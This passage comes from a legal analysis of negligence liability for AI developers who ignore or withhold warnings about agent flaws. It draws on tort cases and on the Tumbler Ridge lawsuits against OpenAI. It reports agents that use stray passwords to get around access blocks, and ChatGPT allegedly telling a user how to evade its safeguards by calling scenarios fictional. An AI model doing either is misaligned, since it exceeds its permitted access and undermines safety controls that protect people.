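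The law could adapt aviation's conditions to prevent abuse. A developer might qualify for protection only if it reported the flaw within a set number of days of finding it, had not deliberately concealed it, and carried out the repair plan that GovAI recommends. To help firm B, the law would also need to make protection conditional on the developer letting the office immediately send other companies a version of the report that omits the developer's name. Under such a rule, A would have had a good reason to report in March, and B could have received the warning while it still had time to test its agent.

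## Whether reasonable care requires a company to learn from others' warnings

None of the AI reporting laws would let the hospital recover its $40 million from firm B, so it would probably sue in negligence. Because firm A kept quiet, the hospital would have to rely on published reports of problems at other companies. If the shutdown happened in May 2027, B's engineers could already have read about the PocketOS deletion and OpenAI's review of its models. The hospital would argue that B should have tested whether its own agent also used login details it happened to find.

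Since at least 1932, US courts have been willing to fault companies for missing available warnings. They would probably expect B to keep track of public warnings about products like its own and to respond sensibly to serious ones. They are much less likely to fault B merely for not belonging to an information-sharing body.

### How courts judge reasonable care

Courts judge a company's care by the risks it knew about or should have known about at the time. An honest belief that nothing will go wrong is no defence. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) illustrates this with Vaughan v. Menlove, an 1837 English case. Menlove's neighbours repeatedly warned him that his hayrick might catch fire, but he thought they were wrong. The hay ignited by itself, and Menlove had to pay for the damage to nearby buildings.

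Judge Learned Hand put the test into algebra in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke adrift and sank while its attendant was ashore. A company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution (not firm B), P is the probability of the accident, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution makes the accident less likely but still possible, P is the reduction in probability.

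Suppose joining a sharing body and acting on its warnings would cost firm B $1 million a year and cut the yearly chance of the $40 million loss from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is 4% of $40 million, or $1.6 million a year. That is more than the $1 million cost, so B should pay for the programme. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Cost per year | Expected saving per year | Should B pay for it? |
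|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 million | $1.6 million | Yes |
| The warnings cut the chance only to 3% | $1 million | $0.8 million | No |
| The chance is 2% to begin with and falls to 0.4% | $1 million | $0.64 million | No |
| The loss would be $20 million | $1 million | $0.8 million | No |
| The programme is more expensive | $2 million | $1.6 million | No |
| B has ten such customers, each with the same risk | $1 million | $16 million | Yes, easily |

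With the other figures unchanged, the answer changes if the cost exceeds $1.6 million, the loss is below $25 million, or the warnings reduce the yearly chance by less than 2.5 percentage points. The number of customers matters most in practice, because B has to read and test each warning only once, no matter how many hospitals it supplies.

The hospital would have to prove these figures, or at least persuade a jury that they more likely than not favour the precaution. The cost is easy to prove, since B's accounts would show what it pays engineers. The probabilities are much harder, because nobody has measured how far warnings reduce AI accidents. Courts rarely do the arithmetic, though, and the formula mainly helps lawyers organise the argument. A jury usually hears evidence about the danger and the available precautions, then decides whether B was careless.

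It also helps to price the parts of the programme separately. Suppose reading public warnings and acting on them would cost B $600,000 and cut the chance of harm from 5% to 2%, while joining a private body would cost the remaining $400,000 and cut it from 2% to 1%. Acting on the warnings would reduce the expected loss by $1.2 million, twice what it costs. Joining would reduce it by another $400,000, which only equals the cost of joining. On these figures, B would be careless to ignore public warnings, but a court could hardly call it careless for not joining.

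Causation has a different threshold. If warnings cut the chance of a shutdown from 5% to 1%, they prevent four shutdowns in five, so the hospital can say they would probably have prevented this one. If they cut it only to 3%, they prevent two in five. The programme would still be worth buying at $500,000, since it would save $800,000. The hospital could therefore show that B was careless but still lose, because heeding the warnings would probably not have prevented the shutdown. To prove causation, it would need evidence about its own accident in addition to these averages.

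### The tugs without working radios

The leading case on missed warnings has unusually good evidence of that kind. On March 7, 1928, the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on that part of their route, in fair weather around midnight on March 8. The next day a gale caught them off Atlantic City. One barge from each tow sank on March 10, after the crews had left.

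A government station at Arlington had been broadcasting weather forecasts twice a day. Four other tugs, each with three loaded barges, had put to sea on the same afternoon as the Hooper and the Montrose, and all four took shelter at the breakwater. After three of their captains testified, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York concluded in *The T.J. Hooper* (1931) that the tugs had stopped because of the radio reports. The Hooper's radio was practically useless, and the Montrose had a home-made set that worked badly. The Hooper's captain admitted that he would "quite likely" have turned in if he had heard the forecast, and the Montrose's captain said he "certainly" would have.

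No statute required tugs like these to carry radios. The trial judge still held their owner liable, largely because he thought almost all tugs used radios. One captain had estimated that 90% of the tugs on that coast did.

The owner appealed, and the case came before Hand, fifteen years before he wrote down his formula. He took a different view of the custom, since many of the radios were the captains' own and only one company supplied them to its tugs, but he still upheld liability. *Jim Whitney Economics 319*, a college course page, reprints the passage in which Hand accepts that reasonable care is usually what people commonly do. He then adds that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must have the last word. A suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable if maintained, and a great protection to the barges.

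Lawyers often cite the case for Hand's statement that a company can be careless even when it does what everyone else does, but he did not need that rule to decide the case. Only some tugs had working radios, so there was no settled custom to overrule, and Hand sided with the owners and captains who had thought radios necessary. AI is in a similar position. A few developers search their records when a competitor announces a failure, and there is almost no evidence of what the many smaller sellers do.

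In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit agreed that the barges were unfit for the voyage, since both leaked and their pumps failed, and the tugs' owner paid the barge owner only half of what the barges were worth. The hospital's claim has a similar weakness, because its staff left login details in files that the agent could read. Most US states reduce a claimant's damages by its share of the fault, so the hospital could recover at most $30 million if a jury put a quarter of the blame on it.

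The decision helps the hospital far more against B than against A. The tug owner was responsible for the barges in its tow, and it was at fault because it had not equipped its tugs to receive a forecast that was already being broadcast. Nobody seems to have argued that the captains who heard the forecast should have passed it on to the Hooper and the Montrose.

B could fairly reply that weather forecasts are easier to use than AI warnings. The forecasts came at fixed times from a source every captain trusted, and they covered the waters where the tugs were sailing. Warnings about AI agents are scattered across company blogs, news reports and private channels, and one company's agent may not behave like another's. The tug owners could have bought radios to hear the forecasts, but B could not have bought access to the warnings that the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange, because their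 channel is closed to firms like B.

The case also does not bind a state court hearing an ordinary negligence claim, because it was a federal shipping case about whether the tugs were fit for sea. But Hurwitz and Lu call it a mainstay of first-year courses on tort law, and a state judge would know the argument.

### How much weight custom and standards carry

Hurwitz and Lu examined how courts have used standards in lawsuits over technology. They use "standards" broadly to cover industry custom, companies' own policies, technical standards and regulations. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", read the results by hand, and collected 107 relevant cases. They summarised each case and outlined their findings. Hurwitz then gave the material to ChatGPT, which looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft of the survey for Hurwitz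 to revise.

They found that defendants almost never win a case just by showing they met a standard, and that missing one is rarely enough for the claimant to win. Courts generally treat a standard as one piece of evidence about what was reasonable. Neither B nor the hospital could therefore end the lawsuit just by proving whether other sellers of AI agents read warnings or ignore them.

Hurwitz and Lu say the survey is not a comprehensive dataset, and they do not report how often each side won. It covers published decisions, which leave out most settlements. One footnote combines the names of two different cases, so a lawyer should check any citation before relying on it. Still, the general finding is credible because it agrees with Hand's opinion and with long-settled doctrine.

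In Crawford v. ITW Food Equipment Group, a federal appeals court accepted that government reports on earlier accidents could be relevant to whether a machine's maker had notice of a danger. The hospital could use the published accounts of the PocketOS deletion in the same way. But in Fillingane v. Siemens, Mississippi's supreme court held that a technical standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. A warning published in June would therefore be poor evidence of what B should have known in May.

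Courts also ask whom a standard is meant to govern. Some have refused to let claimants use workplace-safety rules against a machine's manufacturer, because those rules govern employers. B could make the same objection to the bank regulators' expectation that managers keep up with cyber threats, or to a Forum agreement that only frontier developers have signed.

B's own documents might be more damaging. A company's departure from its own safety practice can be evidence of negligence. If B's manual required engineers to review published incidents every week and nobody had done so since January, the hospital would show the jury the manual. Having no manual would not help B much, because Hurwitz and Lu expect lawsuits over AI to depend partly on whether a company had a defensible safety process at all.

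### When breaking a statute is enough

Occasionally a statute determines in advance what counts as reasonable care. Under negligence per se, a company that breaks a safety statute has failed to take reasonable care if the statute is meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that happened. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of a law requiring headlights at night. They add that courts are more willing to apply the rule when a statute prescribes specific conduct, and that breaking a vaguer one may only be evidence of negligence.

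The violation must also have a logical connection to the carelessness. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), a patient sued someone who had injured her while practising medicine without a licence. New York's highest court would not infer negligence from the missing licence, because a person can treat a patient carefully without one.

The AI reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois would be a weak basis for such a claim against B. They do not apply to B if it built its agent on another company's model. If B instead trained its own frontier model and sent California a required incident report a month late, the hospital would still face three problems.

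- The statute tells developers to notify a state office. It does not tell them to study other companies' failures, so a late report says as little about B's testing as the missing licence said about the treatment in Brown.
- The legislature was concerned with deaths, injuries and catastrophes on the scale of $1 billion. A court could well decide that a $40 million business loss is not the kind of harm it meant to prevent.
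- A punctual report would probably have changed nothing, since the state office does not send such reports to the companies that could act on them.

The hospital might have a stronger argument if B broke its own published commitment. Large developers in California must follow their published safety frameworks. If B's framework said that it would test its products against published incidents within 30 days, and B did not, the violation would concern the conduct that led to the shutdown. A court might still treat the violation only as evidence, because B wrote the rule and the statute is about catastrophic risk.

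Legislators could make the claim much stronger by requiring companies that sell AI agents to monitor published flaws and test for them. The EU already requires something like this of financial firms, which must gather and analyse information about threats. A company that obeyed such a statute could still be sued. Hurwitz and Lu stress that statutes normally set a minimum, and that obeying them protects a company from liability only where the legislature has said so clearly.

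### Equifax received the warning

B would be in a worse position if it had actually received a warning, as Equifax did in 2017. Equifax is one of the three national US credit-reporting companies and holds financial records on hundreds of millions of people. It used Apache Struts, a free software package, for the website where consumers dispute errors in their files. On March 6 of that year, someone reported a serious vulnerability in Struts, and a free fix came out the next day.

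According to the FTC (Federal Trade Commission), which took action against Equifax, the company's security team received a government alert on March 9 and emailed it to more than 400 employees, with instructions to install the repair within 48 hours. The email did not reach the person responsible for the vulnerable part of the dispute website. Within a week, Equifax scanned for software that still needed the repair, but the scanner was misconfigured and missed the website. Hackers had access from May 13 until the end of July and stole personal data on about 147 million people.

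Equifax read the warning, circulated it and set a sensible deadline, but failed to make sure that anyone had done the work.

Consumers sued Equifax, and in January 2019 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia allowed their negligence claim to proceed. The judge reasoned in *In re Equifax, Inc* (2019) that a company can owe a duty of care to the people whose data it holds if it knows of a foreseeable risk to that data and does not take reasonable measures against it. He thought a contrary rule would encourage companies to "turn a blind eye" to known risks. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Northern District of Georgia Rules in Equifax Data Breach Cases* (2019) reports that a companion ruling found Equifax also owed a duty to the financial institutions that had issued payment cards.

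Breaches at other companies also counted against Equifax. It argued that it should not be liable for the hackers' crimes. The judge disagreed because the attack was foreseeable, and he pointed to breaches that Equifax had observed at Target, Anthem and Experian, though none of those companies had sent it a warning. By the same reasoning, B would find it hard to argue that its agent's behaviour was unforeseeable after the news coverage of PocketOS.

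The Equifax ruling is weaker authority than it may seem. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he had to assume that the consumers' account was true. In May 2019, Georgia's supreme court decided another personal data case, *Georgia Department of Labor v. McConnell*, in which a state employee had accidentally emailed the details of 4,757 people to about 1,000 recipients. The court held that one of those people could not sue for negligence, and it disapproved the idea of a general duty to the whole world, on which the Equifax judge had partly relied.

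Lawyers have read that decision narrowly. *Georgia Disallows State-Law Claims for Negligent Disclosure of Personal Data*, from the law firm FBT Gibbons, stresses that nobody in McConnell had alleged a crime or resulting identity theft, whereas the Equifax plaintiffs had alleged both. *Emerging Issues in Data Breach Litigation*, from the law firm FMG, says a later Georgia decision, Bland, did recognise a duty to safeguard personal data. The consumers' case settled, so no jury decided whether Equifax had been careless. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to resolve the claims of consumers, federal agencies and states. That amount shows how expensive mishandling a warning can be, but a settlement does not create a legal rule.

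Equifax also had an easier task than B would have, because it knew which software was flawed and could download a free fix. A warning about an AI agent will more often describe a tendency that nobody can fully remove. B could therefore be excused for not fixing the problem by May. It would be harder to excuse B for leaving the agent with access to every file, or for not telling the hospital to remove the passwords.

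### What scholars would expect of AI developers

Courts have decided very little about how careful AI developers must be, so scholars mostly argue about what the rule should be. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence, with qualifications. Much of the earlier scholarship preferred other rules, such as strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits general-purpose models better because it is flexible and takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

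He would change it in two ways. First, courts would let people sue for economic or emotional injury when a model acts much like a person committing a serious wrong. Second, courts would adopt a malfunction rule. Under it, a claimant could take the case to a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong if the model did something closely resembling a crime or plainly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect.

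Under the malfunction rule, the hospital would not need to show which warnings B had missed. It could point out that an agent that uses somebody else's password to get around a block is behaving rather like a person who breaks into a computer system. B would then want to raise the warnings itself, to show that it had read and tested them. No court has to follow this proposed rule, however, and under existing law the hospital still has to prove carelessness.

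Bryan Choi, in *AI Malpractice* (2024), considers whether AI developers should be judged as doctors are. In most malpractice cases, a doctor who follows accepted professional practice has taken enough care. Choi thinks such a standard could eventually suit parts of AI work on which experts cannot agree, but he favours strict liability for the near term. The medical standard would help B if most sellers of AI agents ignored warnings, but Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will adopt it. AI engineers have no licensing system or professional disciplinary body, so there is less reason to trust their customs than doctors'.

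### Four objections

B's lawyers could argue that the science is too unsettled for anyone to say what careful development requires. This is a good objection to treating an early AI standard as binding because, as Hurwitz and Lu point out, custom gets its authority from accumulated experience, which a new technology has not had time to produce. The objection is weaker when there is a specific warning, since B could put a dummy password in a file and see what its agent does without knowing why agents use stray passwords.

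Hindsight is a more serious problem, because after the shutdown the one warning that mattered will look obvious, even though B may have received it among hundreds of others. If B saw 500 warnings a year and a proper test of each cost $20,000, testing them all would cost $10 million, which no court should expect. Reading each one for half an hour would take 250 hours, which is manageable, and B could then test the few that described serious harm and involved a product like its own. A dated note explaining why B set a warning aside would be its best protection, because it would show the jury how things looked at the time.

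Some people worry that jurors cannot judge technical work. Doctors had the same worry about X-rays, which courts began to admit as evidence in the 1890s. Judges responded by requiring experts to explain the X-rays. They have similar powers over evidence about AI, and can exclude an expert who names a standard without showing how it applies. These powers do not guarantee a good verdict, but the question about B would be simpler than most, since jurors can understand a warning about passwords without knowing how a model works.

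The hospital's entire claim could fail because nobody was physically hurt. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, especially between parties to a contract. The Equifax judge described Georgia's version of this rule, under which a contracting party with only financial losses must normally sue on the contract, but he did not apply it because he found that Equifax had a separate duty to protect the data. The hospital bought its agent from B, so B would argue that their contract governs, and software contracts often cap the seller's liability. The hospital would try to show property damage, such as deleted records, or ask the court to recognise a separate duty, as the Equifax judge did. If the shutdown delayed an operation and a patient died, the restriction on claims for financial loss would not block a claim by the patient's family.

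Ramakrishnan raises a problem about incentives more than fairness to B. He expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company might likewise avoid reading warnings, since the Equifax ruling rested on a risk that Equifax knew about. But a company gains little from ignorance if the court asks what it should have known. In The T.J. Hooper, the tugs' owner lost because its captains had not heard the forecast.

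### Joining, reading and acting

Joining a sharing body is the hardest of these steps to turn into a legal requirement. No court appears to have held a company negligent simply for not joining one. Hand faulted the tugs because their captains missed the forecast, and a captain who learned of it another way would have been just as safe. Membership could still matter if a body was open to B at a modest price and shared important warnings that B could get nowhere else. The hospital would have to identify such a warning and show that B would have received it before May.

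Reading public warnings about one's own kind of product, by contrast, takes little effort and can prevent large losses. Companies that sell software to hospitals can hardly claim that the practice is new. A court could reasonably find B careless if nobody there had looked at published incidents for a year, but expecting B to find an obscure post on the day it appeared would be unreasonable.

The duty to act is clearest once a company has received a serious and relevant warning. Suppose that testing for the password habit and limiting the agent's access would cost $200,000 and prevent 95% of the shutdowns the habit might cause. These precautions pay for themselves if the chance of the $40 million loss is greater than about one in 190. B does not have to follow the sender's recommendations. If it finds that its agent cannot open shared files, for example, it can record that as its reason for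 taking no further action. CISA 2015 does not create a duty to act on a warning, but its wording suggests that it probably leaves this ordinary duty of care in place.

Now suppose A does publish its notice on April 14, and B never reads it. The hospital has a fair argument that B was careless, but it must also show that reading the notice would have prevented the harm. B's engineers might testify, as the tug captains did, about what they would have done. If they say they would have followed A's advice and told customers to remove login details from files, the hospital has a strong case. If they say they would have tested first, the result could depend on how many runs a careful company would have tried. If B's agent misbehaved as often as A's, in 0.7% of blocked runs, B would have needed 99 blocked runs for a better-than-even chance of seeing the problem.

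## Whether reasonable care requires a company to warn others

In March, firm A knew that its agents used stray login details when they were blocked, and a short public notice might have saved the hospital $40 million. A's silence looks careless under Hand's formula, but the hospital will probably lose before a court considers carelessness. The court must first find that A owed the hospital a duty of care (Premise 5), and US law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from a danger they did not create.

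### The rule about strangers

Under the common law, realising that someone needs help does not by itself create a duty to give it. Section 314 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts states this rule. The Restatements are summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, and courts often follow them. In the textbook example, a strong swimmer sees a stranger drowning and walks on. The swimmer has no legal duty to help, however easy the rescue, unless the swimmer pushed the stranger in.

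One reason for the rule is that a general duty to warn would have no obvious limit. If A had to warn the hospital simply because it knew of the danger, any customer of A's who had noticed the same problem would have to warn it too, and so would any researcher the customer had told.

California's supreme court applied the rule in 2021, in Brown v. USA Taekwondo. Athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. The court held that a claimant in such a case must first show a special relationship or some other recognised ground for a duty to protect. Judges may then use factors such as foreseeability to narrow the duty, but not to create one. The claim against the Olympic Committee failed. So in California, the hospital could not establish a duty just by proving that A foresaw the harm and could have sent a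 warning at almost no expense.

A did create a risk when it started selling AI agents, as the hospital might point out, but that risk was to A's own customers. In O'Neil v. Crane Co. (2012), the same court refused to hold makers of pumps and valves responsible for asbestos parts that other companies had supplied. A manufacturer is generally liable for harm caused by another company's product only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination of the two products.

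One notable exception, also from California, is T.H. v. Novartis (2017). The court allowed a claim against the former maker of a brand-name drug, although the mother in the case had taken a competitor's generic version. Federal law required the generic drug to carry the brand-name drug's warnings, so any warning the brand-name company carelessly left out would also be missing from the generic's label. Most courts elsewhere have rejected this kind of liability. Even in California, the ruling would not help the hospital much, because B writes its own instructions and can test its own agent.

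### If A's own agent had done the damage

A's position would be much worse if the hospital had bought its agent from A. Many states require a seller to warn customers about some dangers that it discovers after the sale. Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the seller must do so if a reasonable seller would, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
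- The seller can identify the people who need a warning, and can reasonably assume that they do not know about the risk.
- A warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A would have trouble denying any of these. It had seen the behaviour in March, it knew who its customers were, and it could have emailed them. The hospital could then have removed the passwords from its files. If A had updated every customer's agent at once, it would have less to warn about, though customers might still want to check whether an agent had already used somebody's login. The duty matters most for customers still running the old version.

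The hospital would face some obstacles even here. States differ on how far they accept a duty to warn after sale, and software may not count as a product. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024, the most common answer was that software counted only as part of a physical product. That may be changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The hospital could also rely on ordinary negligence, since the danger came from A's own business. But the section 10 duty covers harm to people and property, so the hospital would have the same difficulty with purely financial losses as in its claim against B.

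### If A and B use the same model

Suppose that A and B compete, as before, but both build their agents on a model from a third firm, C. This makes it easier to foresee that B's agent will behave like A's. A still owes B's customers nothing under the rule about strangers, because sharing a supplier with B does not make A responsible for what B sells.

C is in a different position because it supplies B. Once C knows that its model tends to use stray passwords, it has to consider whether to warn the companies that build on that model. A report from A to C could do more good than an email from A to B, because C knows all its customers and may have a legal duty to warn them. Ordinary negligence law probably does not require A to make that report.

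If A had trained the model and licensed it to B, A would be the supplier, and the hospital could argue that A's own product contributed substantially to the harm. A would at least have to warn B, but not necessarily every hospital. Courts often let a component supplier rely on the maker of the finished product to pass on a warning, if that maker is competent and the reliance is reasonable.

### People who pose a danger: Tarasoff

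The law sometimes requires a person to protect a stranger because of that person's relationship with whoever threatens the stranger. The leading case is Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, recounts that Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors notified the campus police, who released Poddar after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff, and he then killed her.

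In 1976, California's supreme court held that if a therapist realises, or should realise, that a patient is seriously likely to attack a reasonably identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. California later wrote this duty into a statute, and therapists there now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the potential victim and the police. By Lior's count, 29 states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 allow them to disclose threats without requiring it, and four have neither rule.

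B is neither A's patient nor its employee, and A has no authority over what B sells. Tarasoff therefore gives the hospital very little support. But it matters a great deal when an AI company learns that one of its users may be about to hurt someone. The lawsuits over a mass shooting in British Columbia will test how far Tarasoff extends.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she kept using the service through another account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

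OpenAI had considered telling the police about the first account. Lior writes that the company required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others and decided that her messages did not meet that threshold. After the shooting, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police, which is not an admission that the law required it to.

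Survivors, witnesses and victims' families have sued OpenAI in California, where it has its headquarters. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued on September 21. It wants OpenAI to help pay for a replacement school, mental health care and other costs, and it wants a court to order changes to how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

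British Columbia's most damaging allegation against OpenAI, still untested in court, is that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) traces this to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, according to Weichel's September article, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). If a Canadian court heard them under Canadian law, Tarasoff would not be binding. In a motion that became public on December 7, OpenAI also denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. It added that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's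 prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not ruled on the duty to warn by then.

Those refusals suggest that the safeguards often worked, which helps the company, but the families can also present them as 1,800 signs that something was wrong.

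The families also blame ChatGPT's own answers, so their case does not depend entirely on Tarasoff. The magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar made, suggested how to improve it, and told her how she could get around its safeguards by calling her scenarios fictional. If a court accepts that ChatGPT made the attack more likely, OpenAI is no longer a bystander and the ordinary duty of care could apply. The company would still argue that it should not have to pay for a user's crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on this, as they have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings.

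### Should an AI company have to call the police?

Lior favours a narrow duty. A therapist who warns the police breaks a professional promise of confidentiality, which is stronger than the promise a chatbot company has made to its users. It is also relatively clear what OpenAI knew in the Tumbler Ridge case, because software flagged the conversations and people at the company then reviewed them. OpenAI is defending a different kind of case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which it says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

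Privacy law may be less of an obstacle than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI cited the US Stored Communications Act when it tried to keep the chat logs sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, it lets a provider tell the authorities about an emergency that the provider believes in good faith could cause death or serious injury.

The practical objections to a duty to warn are more serious. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a user who describes a shooting may never name a victim. A chatbot company would also have to monitor millions of people, far more than any therapist treats, and some of them use the service to talk about their health or their marriages. Governments could misuse the information collected through this surveillance.

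An invented example shows the problem with false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning a mass shooting. Its software correctly flags 45 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. That gives about 50,000 false alarms, or about 1,100 for every correct flag. If human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false alarms and none of the correct flags, the police still receive 545 reports, 500 of which concern people who are not planning a shooting.

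Whether that is tolerable depends on how the police respond to a report, which could range from a phone call to an armed raid. It does suggest that the duty should start only after trained people have reviewed the conversations and found a serious danger. A company could try to avoid such a duty by not reviewing anything, but Lior thinks courts would reject such wilful blindness, at least where the company already has clear evidence that people are getting hurt.

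Firm A would not face most of these objections, because a warning about a flaw is very different from a report about a person.

| | Telling the police about a user | Telling rivals about a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What the company reveals | Somebody's private conversations | How its own product behaves |
| Who pays for a false alarm | The user, who may have the police at the door | Engineers who run a pointless test |
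| Who might get hurt | Often nobody the company can name | Customers of any company whose product has the flaw |
| The company's link to the danger | The dangerous person is its own user | A competitor sells the dangerous product |
| What the company can do alone | Ban the account, though the user may open another | Repair its own product, but not anyone else's |

As a matter of policy, asking A to send its notice is easier to justify than asking OpenAI to report a user. But A is less likely to be held liable, because it has no relationship with whoever poses the danger. A ruling for the Tumbler Ridge families would therefore do little to help the hospital. It would show that courts are willing to extend Tarasoff to chatbot companies and their users, but A would still have no relationship with B's agent.

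### If A had promised to share

A person who takes on a task to protect others may have to do it carefully, even if they had no duty to take it on. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) covers someone who agrees to provide a service to one party and should recognise that it is necessary to protect another. If they do it carelessly, they can be liable for the resulting physical harm if their carelessness increased the danger, if they had taken over a duty that someone else owed the victim, or if somebody relied on them.

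Suppose A belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has signed its information-sharing agreement. The hospital could argue that A had undertaken to warn others and was careless in sending nothing. This argument is hard to fit into any of the three situations. A's silence left the hospital in the same danger as before, and A never took over B's duty to sell a safe agent. No one relied on A either, since B is outside the Forum and the hospital had probably never heard of the agreement. The agreement also may not require members to share anything.

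The result could change if A had made a definite promise and B had relied on it. Suppose A runs a public warning service and tells subscribers it will report every serious flaw within 14 days. B subscribes and cuts back its own testing because it expects A's warnings. The hospital could then argue that A's silence increased the danger and that B relied on A. Courts disagree about whether a promise is enough if the company never began to carry it out, so A would be more likely to be held liable if it had already sent several warnings and then skipped this one.

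The body that organises the sharing could also owe a duty. In Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks (1996), New Jersey's supreme court upheld a negligence verdict against a trade association that set safety standards for blood banks and had great influence over them. The plaintiff had contracted HIV from a transfusion. A California appeals court rejected a similar claim against the same association in 1999. The Forum has far less influence over B, but the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might come closer to the association's level of influence if its standards governed how most developers report incidents.

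A company that speaks must also avoid dangerous half-truths. In Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District (1997), school officials wrote glowing references for a former employee without mentioning known complaints of sexual misconduct. He then allegedly assaulted a student at his next school. California's supreme court let the student sue over the misleading references, although it did not hold that the officials had to volunteer a warning. Similarly, A might be entitled to say nothing, but it would take a serious risk by publishing a report praising its agents' respect for access limits while knowing about the passwords.

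These rules give companies a reason not to warn others. A firm that says nothing usually isn't liable, but a firm that sends a careless warning, for example one that wrongly tells B its agent is safe, could be liable to someone who relied on it. While CISA 2015 is in force, it would probably protect A from a lawsuit over sending its notice, but not every AI warning qualifies.

### Would a warning have prevented the shutdown?

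Even if a court found that A owed the hospital a duty to warn, the hospital would still need to prove Premise 6, that the warning would probably have prevented the harm. For the warning to work, the notice would have had to reach B, the right engineer would have had to read it, take it seriously and test properly for the behaviour, and B would have had to change the product before May.

Even if each of the four steps is likely, all four together may not be. If each has an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That is too low for a claimant who must show that the whole chain is more likely than not. Each step would need a chance of about 84% for the total to reach 50%. Juries do not calculate like this, but A's lawyers would challenge each step separately, with much the same effect.

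A public notice would also let the hospital protect itself. If there is a 30% chance that the hospital would have read the notice and removed its passwords, independently of what B did, the chance that B or the hospital would have prevented the shutdown rises to 59%. The hospital would therefore want to show that a careful company in A's position would have published its warning. If a careful company would have told only the Forum's members, B would not have received the warning and the hospital's claim would fail.

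B's engineers could testify that they would have acted on a notice from A, but a jury might be sceptical because B would benefit from blaming A. A would then ask what B had done about the warnings that were already public. If the hospital sues both companies, its evidence that B ignored the PocketOS story would make it harder to claim that B would have acted on a notice from A.

Some states help claimants in product cases by presuming that a user would have followed an adequate warning. Courts developed that presumption for sellers and their customers and might not extend it to competitors.

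The Tumbler Ridge families have a similar problem with causation. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account almost eight months before the shooting, so the police would have had plenty of time to act on a report. But the families would need evidence of what the police would have done. In Tarasoff, the police received a warning and still let the person go.

### Creating a duty in other ways

Companies and governments do not have to wait for a court to change the rule about strangers.

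| Route | Who would have to tell whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | A seller tells its customer; a model's user tells its developer | In use for data breaches and other security incidents; much less established for AI flaws |
| Insurance | A policyholder tells its insurer | In use for cyber incidents; a requirement to warn other companies appears to be only an idea |
| Government purchasing | A contractor tells the agency | In use for cyber incidents in defence contracts; US terms for AI have changed since 2024 |
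| Liability statutes | A developer or seller warns the companies and people who use its product | EU rules apply from December 9, 2026; the Future of Life Institute's model bill is only a proposal |

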